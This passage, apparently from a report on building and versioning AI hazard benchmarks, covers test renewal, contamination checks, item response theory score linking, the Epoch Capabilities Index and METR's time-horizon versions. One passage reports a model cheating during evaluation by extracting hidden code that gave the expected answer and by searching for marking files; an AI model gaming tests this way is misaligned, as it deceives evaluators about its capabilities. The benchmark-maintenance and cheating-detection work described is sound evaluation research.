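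Whether the drop came mostly from contamination or from difficulty hardly matters for ruling out the capability. Astra built full attacks on flaws at most three months old and used two previously unknown flaws along the way, so the 39.0% doesn't support a claim that it lacks the skill under either explanation. The maintainer still needs to know the main cause, because it determines whether the next refresh will work. Adding 20 new flaws every few months should keep restoring headroom if the cause was mostly contamination, but if it was mostly difficulty, the next 20 might turn out easier.

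Renewal by date is fast. OpenAI published results on 1 September for flaws dating from as late as August, so the newest items can have taken it a month at most. Lee and Brumley had already written a script that takes a flaw's identifier and assembles most of the test environment. The items don't stay new for long, though, because each is new only to models whose training data ended before it became public. A maintainer has to record the date of every item and the training cut-off of every model, and keep the model off the open internet during the test. In biology the nearest equivalent is unpublished laboratory results, which OpenAI already uses and which stay new until somebody publishes them.

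### Generated variants and tests designed by AI

The easiest way to get new items is to have software change the details of old ones. In the library website example from earlier, a program could move the hidden page and replace "blue-teapot-42" with another string, as many times as the maintainer liked. A model that had memorised the old string would then fail, but one that had learned the method from a published solution would still pass. The task would also be no harder than before.

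Variants also add less statistical precision than their number suggests, because a model that solves one usually solves the others. If a maintainer makes *m* variants of each original task, and a model's results on two variants of the same task have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* items are worth only about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Ten variants of each of 40 tasks make 400 items. With a correlation of 0.8 they are worth about 49, barely more than the original 40. Variants are a good check for memorisation but a poor source of headroom.

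A more ambitious approach is to have a model design whole new tests. METR tried this in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), where models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. According to the same summary, METR placed newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the bar was lower than real usefulness.

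Maintainers can't yet hand renewal over to a model, but models improved enough within a year that this may soon change. METR tested general evaluation design, not hazard tests in particular, and it asked for complete designs. Models may already be good enough for narrower jobs, such as assembling test environments or flagging suspect items for an expert.

Having an AI model design the tasks would raise problems even if the model were competent. A model that writes both a question and its answer key can only set questions it can answer, so the test may leave little room to measure improvement in that model or its successors. This is less of a problem for hacking tasks, because a program can verify a break-in that the model could not have carried out itself. A developer would also have a conflict of interest if its model wrote the test for its next model.

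### Real targets with no known solution

Irregular, which sells evaluations and counts OpenAI and Anthropic among the users of its tests, uses real phones, databases, web services and networks in its *FrontierCyber* challenges. For each challenge, Irregular fixes the system, the security objective, and the model's starting position, including its tools and budget. If the model reaches the objective, the system reveals a hidden string, so a program can confirm the success without anyone having to know in advance how the model would do it.

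This is about as close as a repeatable test can come to real hacking, and a model cannot recall a published solution to a flaw that nobody has found. The drawback is that nobody knows how hard a challenge is. Before any model runs, Irregular predicts each challenge's difficulty from features such as the system's complexity, its defences and how much scrutiny it has already had, and rates it Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. After the runs, it compares the predictions with the models' results. GPT-6 Astra's results only partly matched the predictions. It solved 63% of the Easy challenges and none of the Elite, but it solved more of the Hard challenges (39%) than the Medium (30%).

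Irregular plants markers that show partial progress so that it can learn from a model's failed attempts. For example, it might install an app with a distinctive name on a phone. If that name appears in the model's reasoning when the model should not have been able to see it, the model has probably got past one of the phone's defences.

A flaw that a model discovers can test discovery only once. Irregular reports the flaws to the companies concerned so that they can fix them. The fix removes the flaw from updated systems, and once the details are public, a later model tested on an old version may have read about it. Irregular keeps some old versions as challenges but labels them separately, because exploiting a known flaw is a different skill from finding an unknown one. The software can also go back into the test with its remaining flaws, though the challenge may be harder or easier than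 before. Keeping a flaw secret would preserve the test item but leave the software's users exposed.

This kind of test therefore runs out of usable tasks faster as models improve. If each of Astra's 86 successes had depended on a separate unknown flaw, disclosure would have used up 38% of the suite in one evaluation. The true share is lower, because some challenges depend on known flaws and one flaw may be enough to solve several challenges.

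Time also affects the challenges that no model has solved, because researchers keep publishing new flaws and techniques. Irregular therefore freezes the suite in dated snapshots and warns that a June run of one model is not comparable with a September run of another, even on the same snapshot. Comparing a new model with an old one requires running both at the same time, as Irregular did with Astra and Sol.

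Irregular stands to gain commercially if people believe that older tests are exhausted and its own are not. AISI's and Anthropic's findings agree with its claim about older tests, but its claims for FrontierCyber rest on results that only Irregular can produce. A public institute that relied on the suite should therefore ask to watch some runs and inspect a sample of the challenges.

### Checking new items before release

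A rushed replacement can be worse than the test it replaces. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh et al., 2026) lists tasks that reflect expert knowledge, reliable scoring, and a check that the results support the claims people make from them as requirements for a useful evaluation. Meeting these requirements for a hazard test takes five steps.

First, two independent experts try each item without the answer key, as in an audit of an old test. If they agree with each other but not with the key, the key is probably wrong. If they disagree with each other, the question is ambiguous or the field has no settled answer. Hacking tasks also need a check of the grading program. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a set of 344 tasks based on real software flaws, uses a more elaborate grader that accepts valid answers simpler graders reject. If rejected answers work when an engineer tries them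 by hand, the grader is too strict. Graders can also be too lenient, so Lee and Brumley's grader changes its secret values on every check, which makes an answer copied from an earlier run fail.

The next step is the human baseline, which is easy to get wrong with few participants. METR estimates how long a task takes people by averaging the successful attempts, which leaves out everyone who gave up or failed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failures raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A weak baseline therefore distorts a claim such as "this model matches an expert's full day of work" more than it distorts a trend. If the baseline shifts a lot when the maintainer removes one expert or adds the failed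 attempts, that is a warning sign.

A trial run on older models then shows how hard the new tasks are. Human completion times and expert predictions are unreliable measures of difficulty, as Fithian's analysis and FrontierCyber's middle bands show. If weaker models solve a task more often than stronger ones, the task usually has a fault or a shortcut. If the older models' scores on the whole set do not rise with their known ability, the set is measuring something other than that ability.

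The trial run also shows how long the items are likely to last. On the log-odds scale used in item response theory, the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on CyScenarioBench (27% to 59%) was about 1.36 units. If the best current model solves an item half the time, the solve rate would rise to 80% after one improvement of that size and 94% after two. If it solves an item 10% of the time, the rate would rise to 30%, then 63%, then 87%. Most items in a new version should therefore be ones that the best model nearly always fails, as long as someone has shown they can be solved.

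Running a trial on a developer's servers exposes the items to the developer. To limit this, the tester can run models on its own machines or arrange for the developer to keep no data, which OpenAI offers to eligible customers.

The fourth step is to search for leaked answers. The maintainer looks for the wording of each item on the web and in public code, and gives models the item with an essential part missing. A model that still answers correctly has probably seen the item. Leaks can also occur during the test. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had run in the same set-up, including a case where the model extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. Signs of this appear in the transcript, where the model searches for the marking files or reaches a solution without working towards it. Lee and Brumley automatically check every transcript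 for such behaviour after the test.

The last safeguard is a private reserve of unused items. A maintainer with 120 validated items might divide them into three sets of equal difficulty, use one, and replace it with the next on a fixed date, keeping a few anchor items unchanged to link the versions. A new model then takes both the used set and one that no developer has seen. If it does clearly better on the used set, those items have leaked. With 40 items in each set and scores around 80%, a gap of less than about 18 points could be chance, so a small reserve detects only serious leaks. OpenAI applies the same idea to its jailbreak tests, which measure whether adversarial prompts can get past a model's refusals. Half of the prompts come from an attacking model that OpenAI did not use to generate training data.

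A reserve does nothing about saturation. The maintainer matched the two sets for difficulty, so models that can solve the first will solve the second too. Keeping tasks secret also prevents outsiders from scrutinising or building on them, as Ghosh and colleagues stress.

### How many versions to prepare at once

All this checking adds to the build time, so a maintainer must have more versions in preparation at once. If a version takes *B* months to build and validate and stays useful for *L* months, the maintainer must release a new one every *L* months to avoid a gap. Each version is in preparation for *B* months, so on average *B*/*L* versions must be in preparation at any time.

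With *B* = 5 and *L* = 4, the answer is 1.25. One team would finish a version every five months, and each would stay useful for four, so the suite would lack a useful test for one month in every five. Two teams can close the gap by starting four months apart. Each begins a new version every eight months, spends five months building it, and has three left for audits and repairs. If the useful life fell to three months, two teams would still be enough (5/3 is about 1.7), but at two months the maintainer would need three teams (5/2 = 2.5).

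Shortening the build time helps as much as adding people. If a refresh by date takes one month to build and lasts four months, *B*/*L* is 0.25, and one team could in principle maintain four such tests. A maintainer could so use frequent refreshes by date for most of the suite and reserve slow builds for skills that nothing else can test.

The rule sets how many versions to build but not how hard to make them. A version that takes five months to build and lasts four must still separate models nine months after work on it began. At OpenAI's recent pace of a leading model about every two months, that is roughly four releases later. If the designers make the tasks only hard enough to challenge the models they can test on the first day, *L* may be close to zero, as it was for Zero Energy. Adding teams would not help, because each would deliver a test that the newest models could already pass.

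## How to put scores from two versions on one scale

A new version breaks the trend line unless the maintainer converts the scores to one scale. Suppose version 1 of a hacking benchmark has 100 tasks and version 2 has 100 harder ones. Model A scores 88% on version 1 and 50% on version 2. A chart that joined these percentages would make hacking ability appear to drop sharply when version 2 came out.

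Adding a fixed number of points to every version 2 score doesn't repair the chart, because the gap between versions differs by model. Model A scores 38 points lower on version 2 than on version 1, but model B scores only 26 points lower (68% instead of 94%). Either correction would also push a newer model with 80% on version 2 above 100%, to 118% with A's gap or 106% with B's.

### Anchor items and bridge models

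To convert scores properly, the maintainer needs something that both versions share, either items or models.

*Anchor items* are old items kept unchanged in the new version. If version 2 keeps 20 tasks from version 1 and adds 80 new ones, a new model's results on the 20 show how it compares with older models, and its results on the 80 then show how hard the new tasks are. This assumes that the anchors are as hard as they used to be and test the same mix of skills as the other tasks. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* uses the same principle to compare models from different periods, holding each item's estimated difficulty fixed from one half-year to the next.

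*Bridge models* are models that testers run on both versions, as with A and B above. This design suits AI better than people. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* that human examinees can rarely answer every question in a large collection, whereas every model can. Using bridge models also lets the maintainer replace all the items at once, which matters if the old ones have leaked.

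This assumes that the same model takes both versions of the benchmark, with the same tools and token budget, and that it has not seen the answers to either. Even the first condition is easy to get wrong. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), some testers ran an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and others ran the much stronger April version, which confused comparisons with GPT-5.5. If a maintainer used the early version's score on one benchmark and the April version's score on another, the second benchmark would look easier than it is.

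Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and keep, avoid this problem, and no developer can withdraw them. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) lists repeated testing of a panel of such models among the features of a good measurement programme. Open-weight models tend to be weaker than the best closed models, though, and may score close to zero on a hard new version.

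### A worked link

Item response theory supplies the common scale. In the one-parameter form used earlier to measure item information, also known as the Rasch model, a model of ability θ solves an item of difficulty b with probability

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

Rearranging the formula gives θ − b = ln(P/(1 − P)), the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The difference is measured in *logits*. Each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of success on every item by about 2.7. Chess ratings work the same way, with the opponent's strength in place of the item's difficulty.

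To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that all tasks within a version are equally hard, and we set the difficulty of version 1 to zero.

| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% (1.99 logits) | 50% (0.00 logits) | 1.99 |
| B | 94% (2.75 logits) | 68% (0.75 logits) | 2.00 |

A's 38-point drop and B's 26-point drop are both about 2.0 logits, which implies that version 2 is about 2.0 logits harder than version 1. Model C is new and has taken only version 2, where it scores 80%. That puts it 1.4 logits above the difficulty of version 2, or about 3.4 on the version 1 scale. It would therefore score about 97% on version 1. The trend line now rises from 2.0 for A to 2.8 for B and 3.4 for C.

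Real bridge models rarely agree this well. With 100 tasks in each version, chance alone would typically make A's and B's estimates differ by about half a logit. The link has a standard error of about 0.3. After including the uncertainty in C's own score, C's equivalent score on version 1 could be from about 93% to 98%. Cutting the link's standard error to 0.2 would take either more bridge models or roughly 210 tasks per version.

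Assuming that all tasks are equally difficult can also understate the gap between models. If half of a version's tasks had a difficulty of −2 and the other half +2, a model with an ability of 0 would score 50%, and one with an ability of 2 would score 74%. Treating the tasks as equally difficult would shrink the estimated gap from two logits to about one. A maintainer with task-by-task results should therefore estimate each task's difficulty separately.

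A second parameter, *discrimination*, lets some items separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

The larger a is, the more steeply the chance of success climbs as ability passes b. If a is small, weak models sometimes succeed on the item and strong ones sometimes fail. The extra parameter usually improves the fit to real tests, but estimating it takes more data, and a one-logit gain in ability no longer has the same effect on every item.

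If the items in version 2 separate strong models from weak ones more or less sharply overall than those in version 1, linking the scores requires stretching the scale as well as shifting it. Costa checked this for seven models that METR had run on two versions of its time-horizon suite and found a slope of 1.21 on a logarithmic scale (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), where a pure shift would give 1. A doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold rise on the new one.

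Seven models are too few to measure a slope well. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a pure shift would take about 23 to 31 shared models, if their scores were as noisy and as bunched as those in the existing data. Choosing bridge models from across the whole range of ability would probably lower that number. Few hazard tests have been run on close to 23 models in two versions, so most maintainers will have to assume a slope rather than measure it.

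### How links fail

Scores near the ceiling make poor links. On a 100-task benchmark, one more solved task raises a score from 98% to 99%, a difference of 0.7 logits, and shifts a link that rests on one bridge model by the same amount. A score of 100% gives no finite estimate, because the formula reaches 100% only at infinite ability. On Cybench, Claude Opus 4.6's first score of 93% would have placed it 2.6 logits above the benchmark's difficulty, but its revised score of 100% gives no finite estimate.

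Faulty items cause similar problems. If 5 of the 100 tasks in version 1 were impossible, A would really have solved 88 of the 95 valid tasks and B 94. Version 2 would then appear 2.5 logits harder based on A's scores and 3.8 logits harder based on B's. A difference like that between the estimates from two bridge models is a good reason to audit the old version before trusting the link.

A bridge model also has to score well above zero on the new version. Scores between 10% and 90% cover a band 4.4 logits wide. If version 2 is 2.0 logits harder, the bands for the two versions overlap by 2.4 logits, and any model in the overlap makes a good bridge. The overlap disappears if version 2 is 4.4 logits harder. The need for overlap conflicts with the earlier advice to fill a new version with tasks that the best model nearly always fails. The new version therefore needs to include some tasks of medium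 difficulty to link the two scales, even though those tasks will saturate early.

Success rates on AISI's Zero Energy range cannot link scores from two versions. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range, and the two models that followed solved it on every completed run, so no model has a success rate between 0% and 100%. Counting the steps a model completes might still give a link.

The maintainer has to finish version 2 and run the bridge models on it before version 1 saturates. After that, the only models that still give usable scores on version 1 are old ones, and those may fail everything in version 2. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, GPT-6 Astra scored about 1.4 logits higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. At that pace, the leading model would pass through the 10–90% band in about three releases.

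Anchors leak into training data, which makes them look easier over time and makes progress look faster than it is. A new model with an ability of 2.0 should solve half of the anchors with a difficulty of 2.0. If it has seen some of the solutions and solves 73%, its estimated ability is 3.0, which is one logit too high. The new tasks then also look one logit too hard, because a model that strong should have solved more of them.

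If only a few anchors have leaked, they will have become easier relative to the others, and the maintainer can drop them. If all of them have leaked together, the new models' results won't reveal it, but results from a bridge model trained before the leak would, because the anchors would be as hard for it as before. This is a strong reason to use both designs.

Bridge models can be contaminated too. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on the original ExploitBench and 5.5% on OpenAI's rebuild from newer flaws, which would make the rebuild 4.1 logits harder. Under the looser limits that raised its rebuild score to 11.5%, the gap would be 3.3 logits. Some unknown part of the gap may come from solutions Sol had memorised. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original, so it can't be used to estimate the gap. With only one usable bridge model and such an uncertain gap, the two versions are better left as separate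 series.

Errors accumulate when a maintainer chains links together, even if each link is good. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.2, four in a row have a standard error of √(4 × 0.2²) = 0.4. A suite that changes version every four months would reach that point in sixteen months. Errors in the same direction, such as those caused by leaks, add up faster, so four errors of 0.2 total 0.8. The maintainer can check the latest version directly against an early one by running a few old models on every version for as long as they give usable scores.

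Finally, if a new version measures a different skill, no link between the two sets of scores is valid. For example, linking a quiz about network security to a simulated network attack would produce a number with no clear meaning. One warning sign is that estimates of how much harder the new version is differ between bridge models from different developers. Similar estimates are weaker evidence that the versions measure the same skill than they seem, because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others.

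### How school testing keeps a trend

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US government programme that tests samples of pupils, has faced these problems too. Its long-term trend series has tracked reading since 1971 and mathematics since 1973, comparing 9-, 13- and 17-year-olds with earlier pupils of the same age. NAEP keeps many of its questions secret and reuses them in later rounds as anchors.

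In 1986, average NAEP reading scores for 9- and 17-year-olds had fallen implausibly far in two years. Investigators traced much of the fall to changes in how NAEP presented the questions, including their order and timing, even though the wording of the anchor questions had stayed the same. In an AI test, a new token budget or set of tools could shift scores in the same way.

When NAEP modernised the series in 2004, it gave the old test to one random sample of pupils and the new test to another in the same year. The two groups were alike on average, so any difference in their results came from the tests. The maintainer of an AI benchmark can do better by giving both tests to the same models. NAEP does not link scores when the content has changed too much. When it revised its separate mathematics test for twelfth-graders in 2005, it started a new trend line.

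NAEP has thousands of test-takers, and their average ability changes slowly, so a question can stay useful for many years. AI models improve much faster, and a scale for them has to cover a far wider range of ability. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares this to *vertical scaling*, which joins tests for different school years to follow children as they grow up. Depending on the method, children's progress appears to speed up or slow down as they get older, and there is little evidence to show which method is right.

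### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the bridge-model design to dozens of benchmarks at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. It uses the two-parameter formula, but with a whole benchmark in place of a single item:

score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which depends on how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. Their first data set had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible pairs. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no benchmark in common, but a chain of models and benchmarks in between connects them.

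The index has since grown to 264 models and 59 benchmarks, including Cybench and ExploitBench, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as 0% and, where it knows the share of faulty items, the highest achievable score counts as 100%. On the first version of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, that share was at least 40%. For models tested on both versions, Epoch AI uses only the newer score, so those models do not link the two versions directly.

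To handle the ceiling, Epoch AI's *Methodology* treats a perfect score as 99.9%, which keeps the estimate finite, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Epoch AI sets the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and all other scores are relative to these two. Each new batch of data changes the whole fit, so an old model's score can move slightly even if nobody has retested it. Anyone who quotes an ECI score should therefore give the date.

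The slopes also help predict how long a benchmark will last. WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual data sets, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, have the same difficulty on the ECI scale. But a model needs to gain about 35 points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI reports that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the leading model would cross this range in about two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI. Builders of hazard tests could make their tests last longer by including tasks of widely varying difficulty.

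Using whole benchmarks as items lets Epoch AI include tests whose task-by-task results are not public. However, Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding information. They also think the index probably overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

A single number cannot show specialisation either. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's models showed roughly the reverse pattern.

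### Indices for hacking and biology

Epoch AI has already built an index for hacking. The first version, from June 2026, combined about fifteen benchmarks, including Cybench, CyberGym, and AISI's capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges. It put Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Many of the tests people first used to compare the two models were close to saturated, but newer, harder tests showed the gap between them.

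Setting the ceilings took some guesswork. Epoch AI set CyberGym's at 95% and suspected that this was still too high. For ExploitGym, a set of 898 real software flaws, it used 65%, because the test's developers estimated that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow a full attack. The result for ExploitGym did not depend much on the exact ceiling.

The benchmarks also use different scoring rules, allowing anywhere from one attempt to sixteen. The formula can handle this only if every model on a given benchmark is tested the same way, in which case a generous rule just makes the benchmark look easier. CyScenarioBench may not meet this condition. Epoch AI writes that Irregular confirmed the scores were comparable between laboratories, but Anthropic later stated that each laboratory's tasks are unique to it. Both can be true if Irregular matched the task sets for difficulty, but then the comparison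 is only as reliable as that matching.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes the current version, which adds 34 hacking benchmarks to the general data. It also warns that the method scales every domain index to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Such an index can show that one model jumped ahead in hacking, but not whether hacking ability has grown faster than general ability over several years. To find that out, a maintainer would need to fit the hazard benchmarks separately and set the units using two old models' results on those benchmarks alone.

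For biology, SecureBio publishes a "Bio Capabilities Index" that uses the ECI's method, on a dashboard covering nine companies' models and more than a dozen measures. Its data should be more consistent than Epoch AI's hacking data, because SecureBio runs its evaluations with identical configurations. Refusals are still a problem, because counting them as failures would make a cautious model look incapable, while leaving them out would mean scoring models on different questions. SecureBio writes its own questions, so it could also fit the statistical model question by question, as Ellison and colleagues did at RAND for biology benchmarks.

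Private tests are harder to include in an index. OpenAI's own biology tests have published results only for OpenAI's models, so only those models can link the tests to the rest of the index. If OpenAI's models were unusually good at what one of these tests measures, the index would underestimate the test's difficulty. Running another developer's model on the test a few times would fix this.

### Do the units mean anything?

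According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the ECI scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis argues that no scale of AI capability has equal units. A test measures how often a model answers correctly. That rate should rise with real ability at, say, hacking, but the relationship could follow any upward curve, so equal steps on the scale may not be equal steps in ability.

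METR's time horizons show how much the apparent size of an improvement depends on the scale. The 50% horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, the increase was larger than all the progress from zero to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it was 1.3 doublings, a modest step among many.

The ECI does not use minutes, but Lewis objects that the spacing between its scores comes from the formula. The logistic curve determines how many points a rise from 50% to 73% is worth, and the method assumes the same basic curve shape for every benchmark. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line with flat ends, which fitted the data about as well, so the data are not enough to determine which spacing is right. The broad picture is similar with either one.

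This matters most for claims about acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Lewis suggests that the tests may have caused some of this. Many of the benchmarks introduced from 2024 onward test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which the reasoning models were good at, and their slopes are about 1.5 times as steep on average. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, and it is also consistent with a real acceleration. The same ambiguity could arise with a hazard suite if its new version favoured a skill that developers had recently begun to train.

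Claims that depend only on order survive the objection, because stretching or squeezing the scale leaves the order of the models unchanged.

| Claim | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| Model C is better than model B at these tasks | Yes |
| A model has passed the expert average | Yes |
| One company reached a given level eight months after another | Yes, since both crossed the same point on the scale |
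| One gain was far larger than another | Roughly, if the difference is very large |
| Progress has doubled in speed | No |

Epoch AI's finding that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend depends partly on the choice of scale. It compares dates, but the comparison relies on extending a straight trend line, and a line that is straight on one scale may curve on another.

The result of the worked link also mostly holds. If the two versions measure the same skill, the models' ranking alone is enough to show that model C would score above 94% on version 1, because it beat model B on version 2. The estimate of 97% depends on the logistic curve, but a curve based on the normal distribution gives 98%. Decisions about safeguards usually depend on whether a model has passed a set level, so the choice of curve matters little unless the model is close to that level.

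## How to number, freeze and retire versions

Linked scores stay comparable only if each version of a benchmark stays the same after the maintainer measures the link, so the maintainer has to freeze everything that could alter a score and give a new number to anything that changes. The best documented case is METR's time-horizon series, which began in March 2025 and estimates the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time. METR has since changed the tasks, the testing software and the statistical code, and outsiders can check most of the effects because METR publishes its data.

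### What to freeze

Some of the things to freeze are obvious: the items and their files, the answer key, the marking program, the number of attempts, and the treatment of refusals. For a private test, the maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the files, so an auditor can later confirm that nobody has altered them.

The testing software is easier to overlook. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) moved from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. It ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. With Inspect, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Much of this is noise, but o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better under Vivaria.

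The statistical code belongs on the list too. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) explains that its code mistakenly included a penalty term until 3 March 2026, so the fitted curves were not the best fit to the data. In January, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes. The later figure was 293 minutes, and the correction probably explains most of the difference.

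The definition of the headline number also needs to be frozen. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* redefines the horizon as the longest task length at which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. By that definition, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Either definition can be useful, but a chart that switched between them would falsely show a large acceleration.

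Freezing the token budget puts newer models at a disadvantage, because they make better use of large budgets. In AISI's hacking series, a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task keeps results comparable but understates what models can do, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* METR instead adapts its testing to each model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that hosts the series, testers choose a model's tools on a small set of practice tasks and later check whether it had enough tokens.

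AISI's approach is better for tracking a trend, and METR's is better for ruling out a dangerous capability. A hazard suite has to support both, so its maintainer should run each model once under the frozen conditions and once with the best tools and budget available, and publish the results as two series.

### Repairs and new versions

To decide whether a change is a repair, the maintainer can ask whether any model would have seen or done anything different. If not, the saved runs are still valid, and the maintainer can rescore every model without running it again. A three-part number, as in software, can show which kind of change took place:

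| Change | Example | What the maintainer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the answer key, the marking, a human baseline or the analysis code | 2.1.3 to 2.1.4 | Rescore every model from saved runs and republish all the scores |
| Withdraw a faulty item | 2.1.3 to 2.1.4 | Rescore every model without it |
| Add or reword items, or change the tools, budget or number of attempts | 2.1 to 2.2 | Run bridge models on both versions and link the scores |
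| Measure a different skill, or lose the link | 2 to 3 | Start a new trend line |

In Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. Most of the removed and updated tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that let a model cheat. Thirteen of the updated tasks got only a new estimate of how long they take people, which is a repair. The other 40 got new definitions, so old runs on them no longer counted. That leaves 115 tasks, about half of the new suite, that were the same for models in both versions and can serve as anchors.

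Calling the result 1.1 fits the rule, but the March code correction should have produced version 1.1.1. METR instead recorded the correction in a dated change log on the series' page, so "Time Horizon 1.1" quoted without a date could mean either set of numbers.

### Which models to rerun, and how long versions should overlap

METR reran 14 of the 33 models it had measured on the first version. Some of the others were no longer available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools, and other models were too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend.

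METR ran GPT-4-32k-0314 and o1-preview on its new tasks before the two models were withdrawn, still using the old testing software. When a developer announces that it will withdraw a model, the benchmark's maintainer should likewise run that model on every unreleased task, including those that still need checking. The maintainer can discard faulty tasks later, but can't run the model after it has been withdrawn.

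About eight models is a workable number to rerun: the three strongest, three from the middle of the old version's range, and two open-weight models. METR says a full evaluation of a new model typically takes at least one to two weeks. Evaluating eight in a row could take two to four months, though reruns should be quicker because the testers have already settled on the tools.

Reruns also need fewer attempts than the six METR makes at each task. Fithian and co-author Drew Nguyen found that in 83% of cases a model either solved a task on every attempt or failed it on every attempt, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent. Repeated attempts therefore add little information, and two per task would give almost as precise a link as six, for a third of the cost.

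The overlap is best counted in model releases, because each release supplies a new bridge model. In the earlier simplified linking example, where version 2 is 2.0 logits harder, suppose that each release of a leading model adds 1.4 logits. On version 1, the best model then needs about 1.6 releases to go from 50% to 90%, but only 0.6 to go from 80% to 90%.

If the maintainer introduces version 2 when the best model scores 50% on version 1, that model will score about 12% on version 2, and both it and its successor will give usable scores on both versions. If the maintainer waits until the best model scores 80%, that model will probably be the last to give usable scores on both. Real suites mix easy and hard tasks, which gives the maintainer more time to introduce version 2.

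Two versions should therefore overlap for at least two model releases, or about four months at OpenAI's recent pace. If a suite's versions last only four months each, two will nearly always be in use, and the maintainer has to budget for running both.

### How a new version changed METR's trend

The move to Time Horizon 1.1 made progress look faster. METR published doubling times for three periods:

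| Models released | Time Horizon 1 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (reusing old estimates for the earliest models) |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Each row covers the same period and mostly the same models, so comparing across it shows the effect of the new version. For models from 2023 onward, the doubling time fell by 21%, which means 26% more doublings a year, even though nothing about AI had changed. The trend line became steeper because the estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5.

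Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, released two years later, the horizon grew 34-fold on the old version of the benchmark and 89-fold on the new one. It therefore doubled every 4.7 months on the old version and every 3.7 months on the new one.

In each version's column, the doubling time is about a third shorter for models from 2024 onward than for models from 2023 onward. The new version did not create that acceleration, so it is probably real, although a bias in the tasks the versions share could affect both.

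The unchanged figure for the whole period is less reassuring than it looks, because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

METR notes that the new doubling time lies within the old version's confidence interval, but explains that this is weak reassurance because the interval describes how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. The new version kept most of the old ones. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, counts 155 shared tasks and 1,707 shared runs, and concludes that the two releases are not independent replications.

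According to METR, the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty because they were chosen without rigid criteria. A maintainer can reduce this problem by setting the share of tasks for each skill and difficulty level before anyone writes new ones.

### How the suite ran out

METR released Time Horizon 1.1 on 29 January 2026. It increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. The new tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. For Opus 4.5, the upper limit of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

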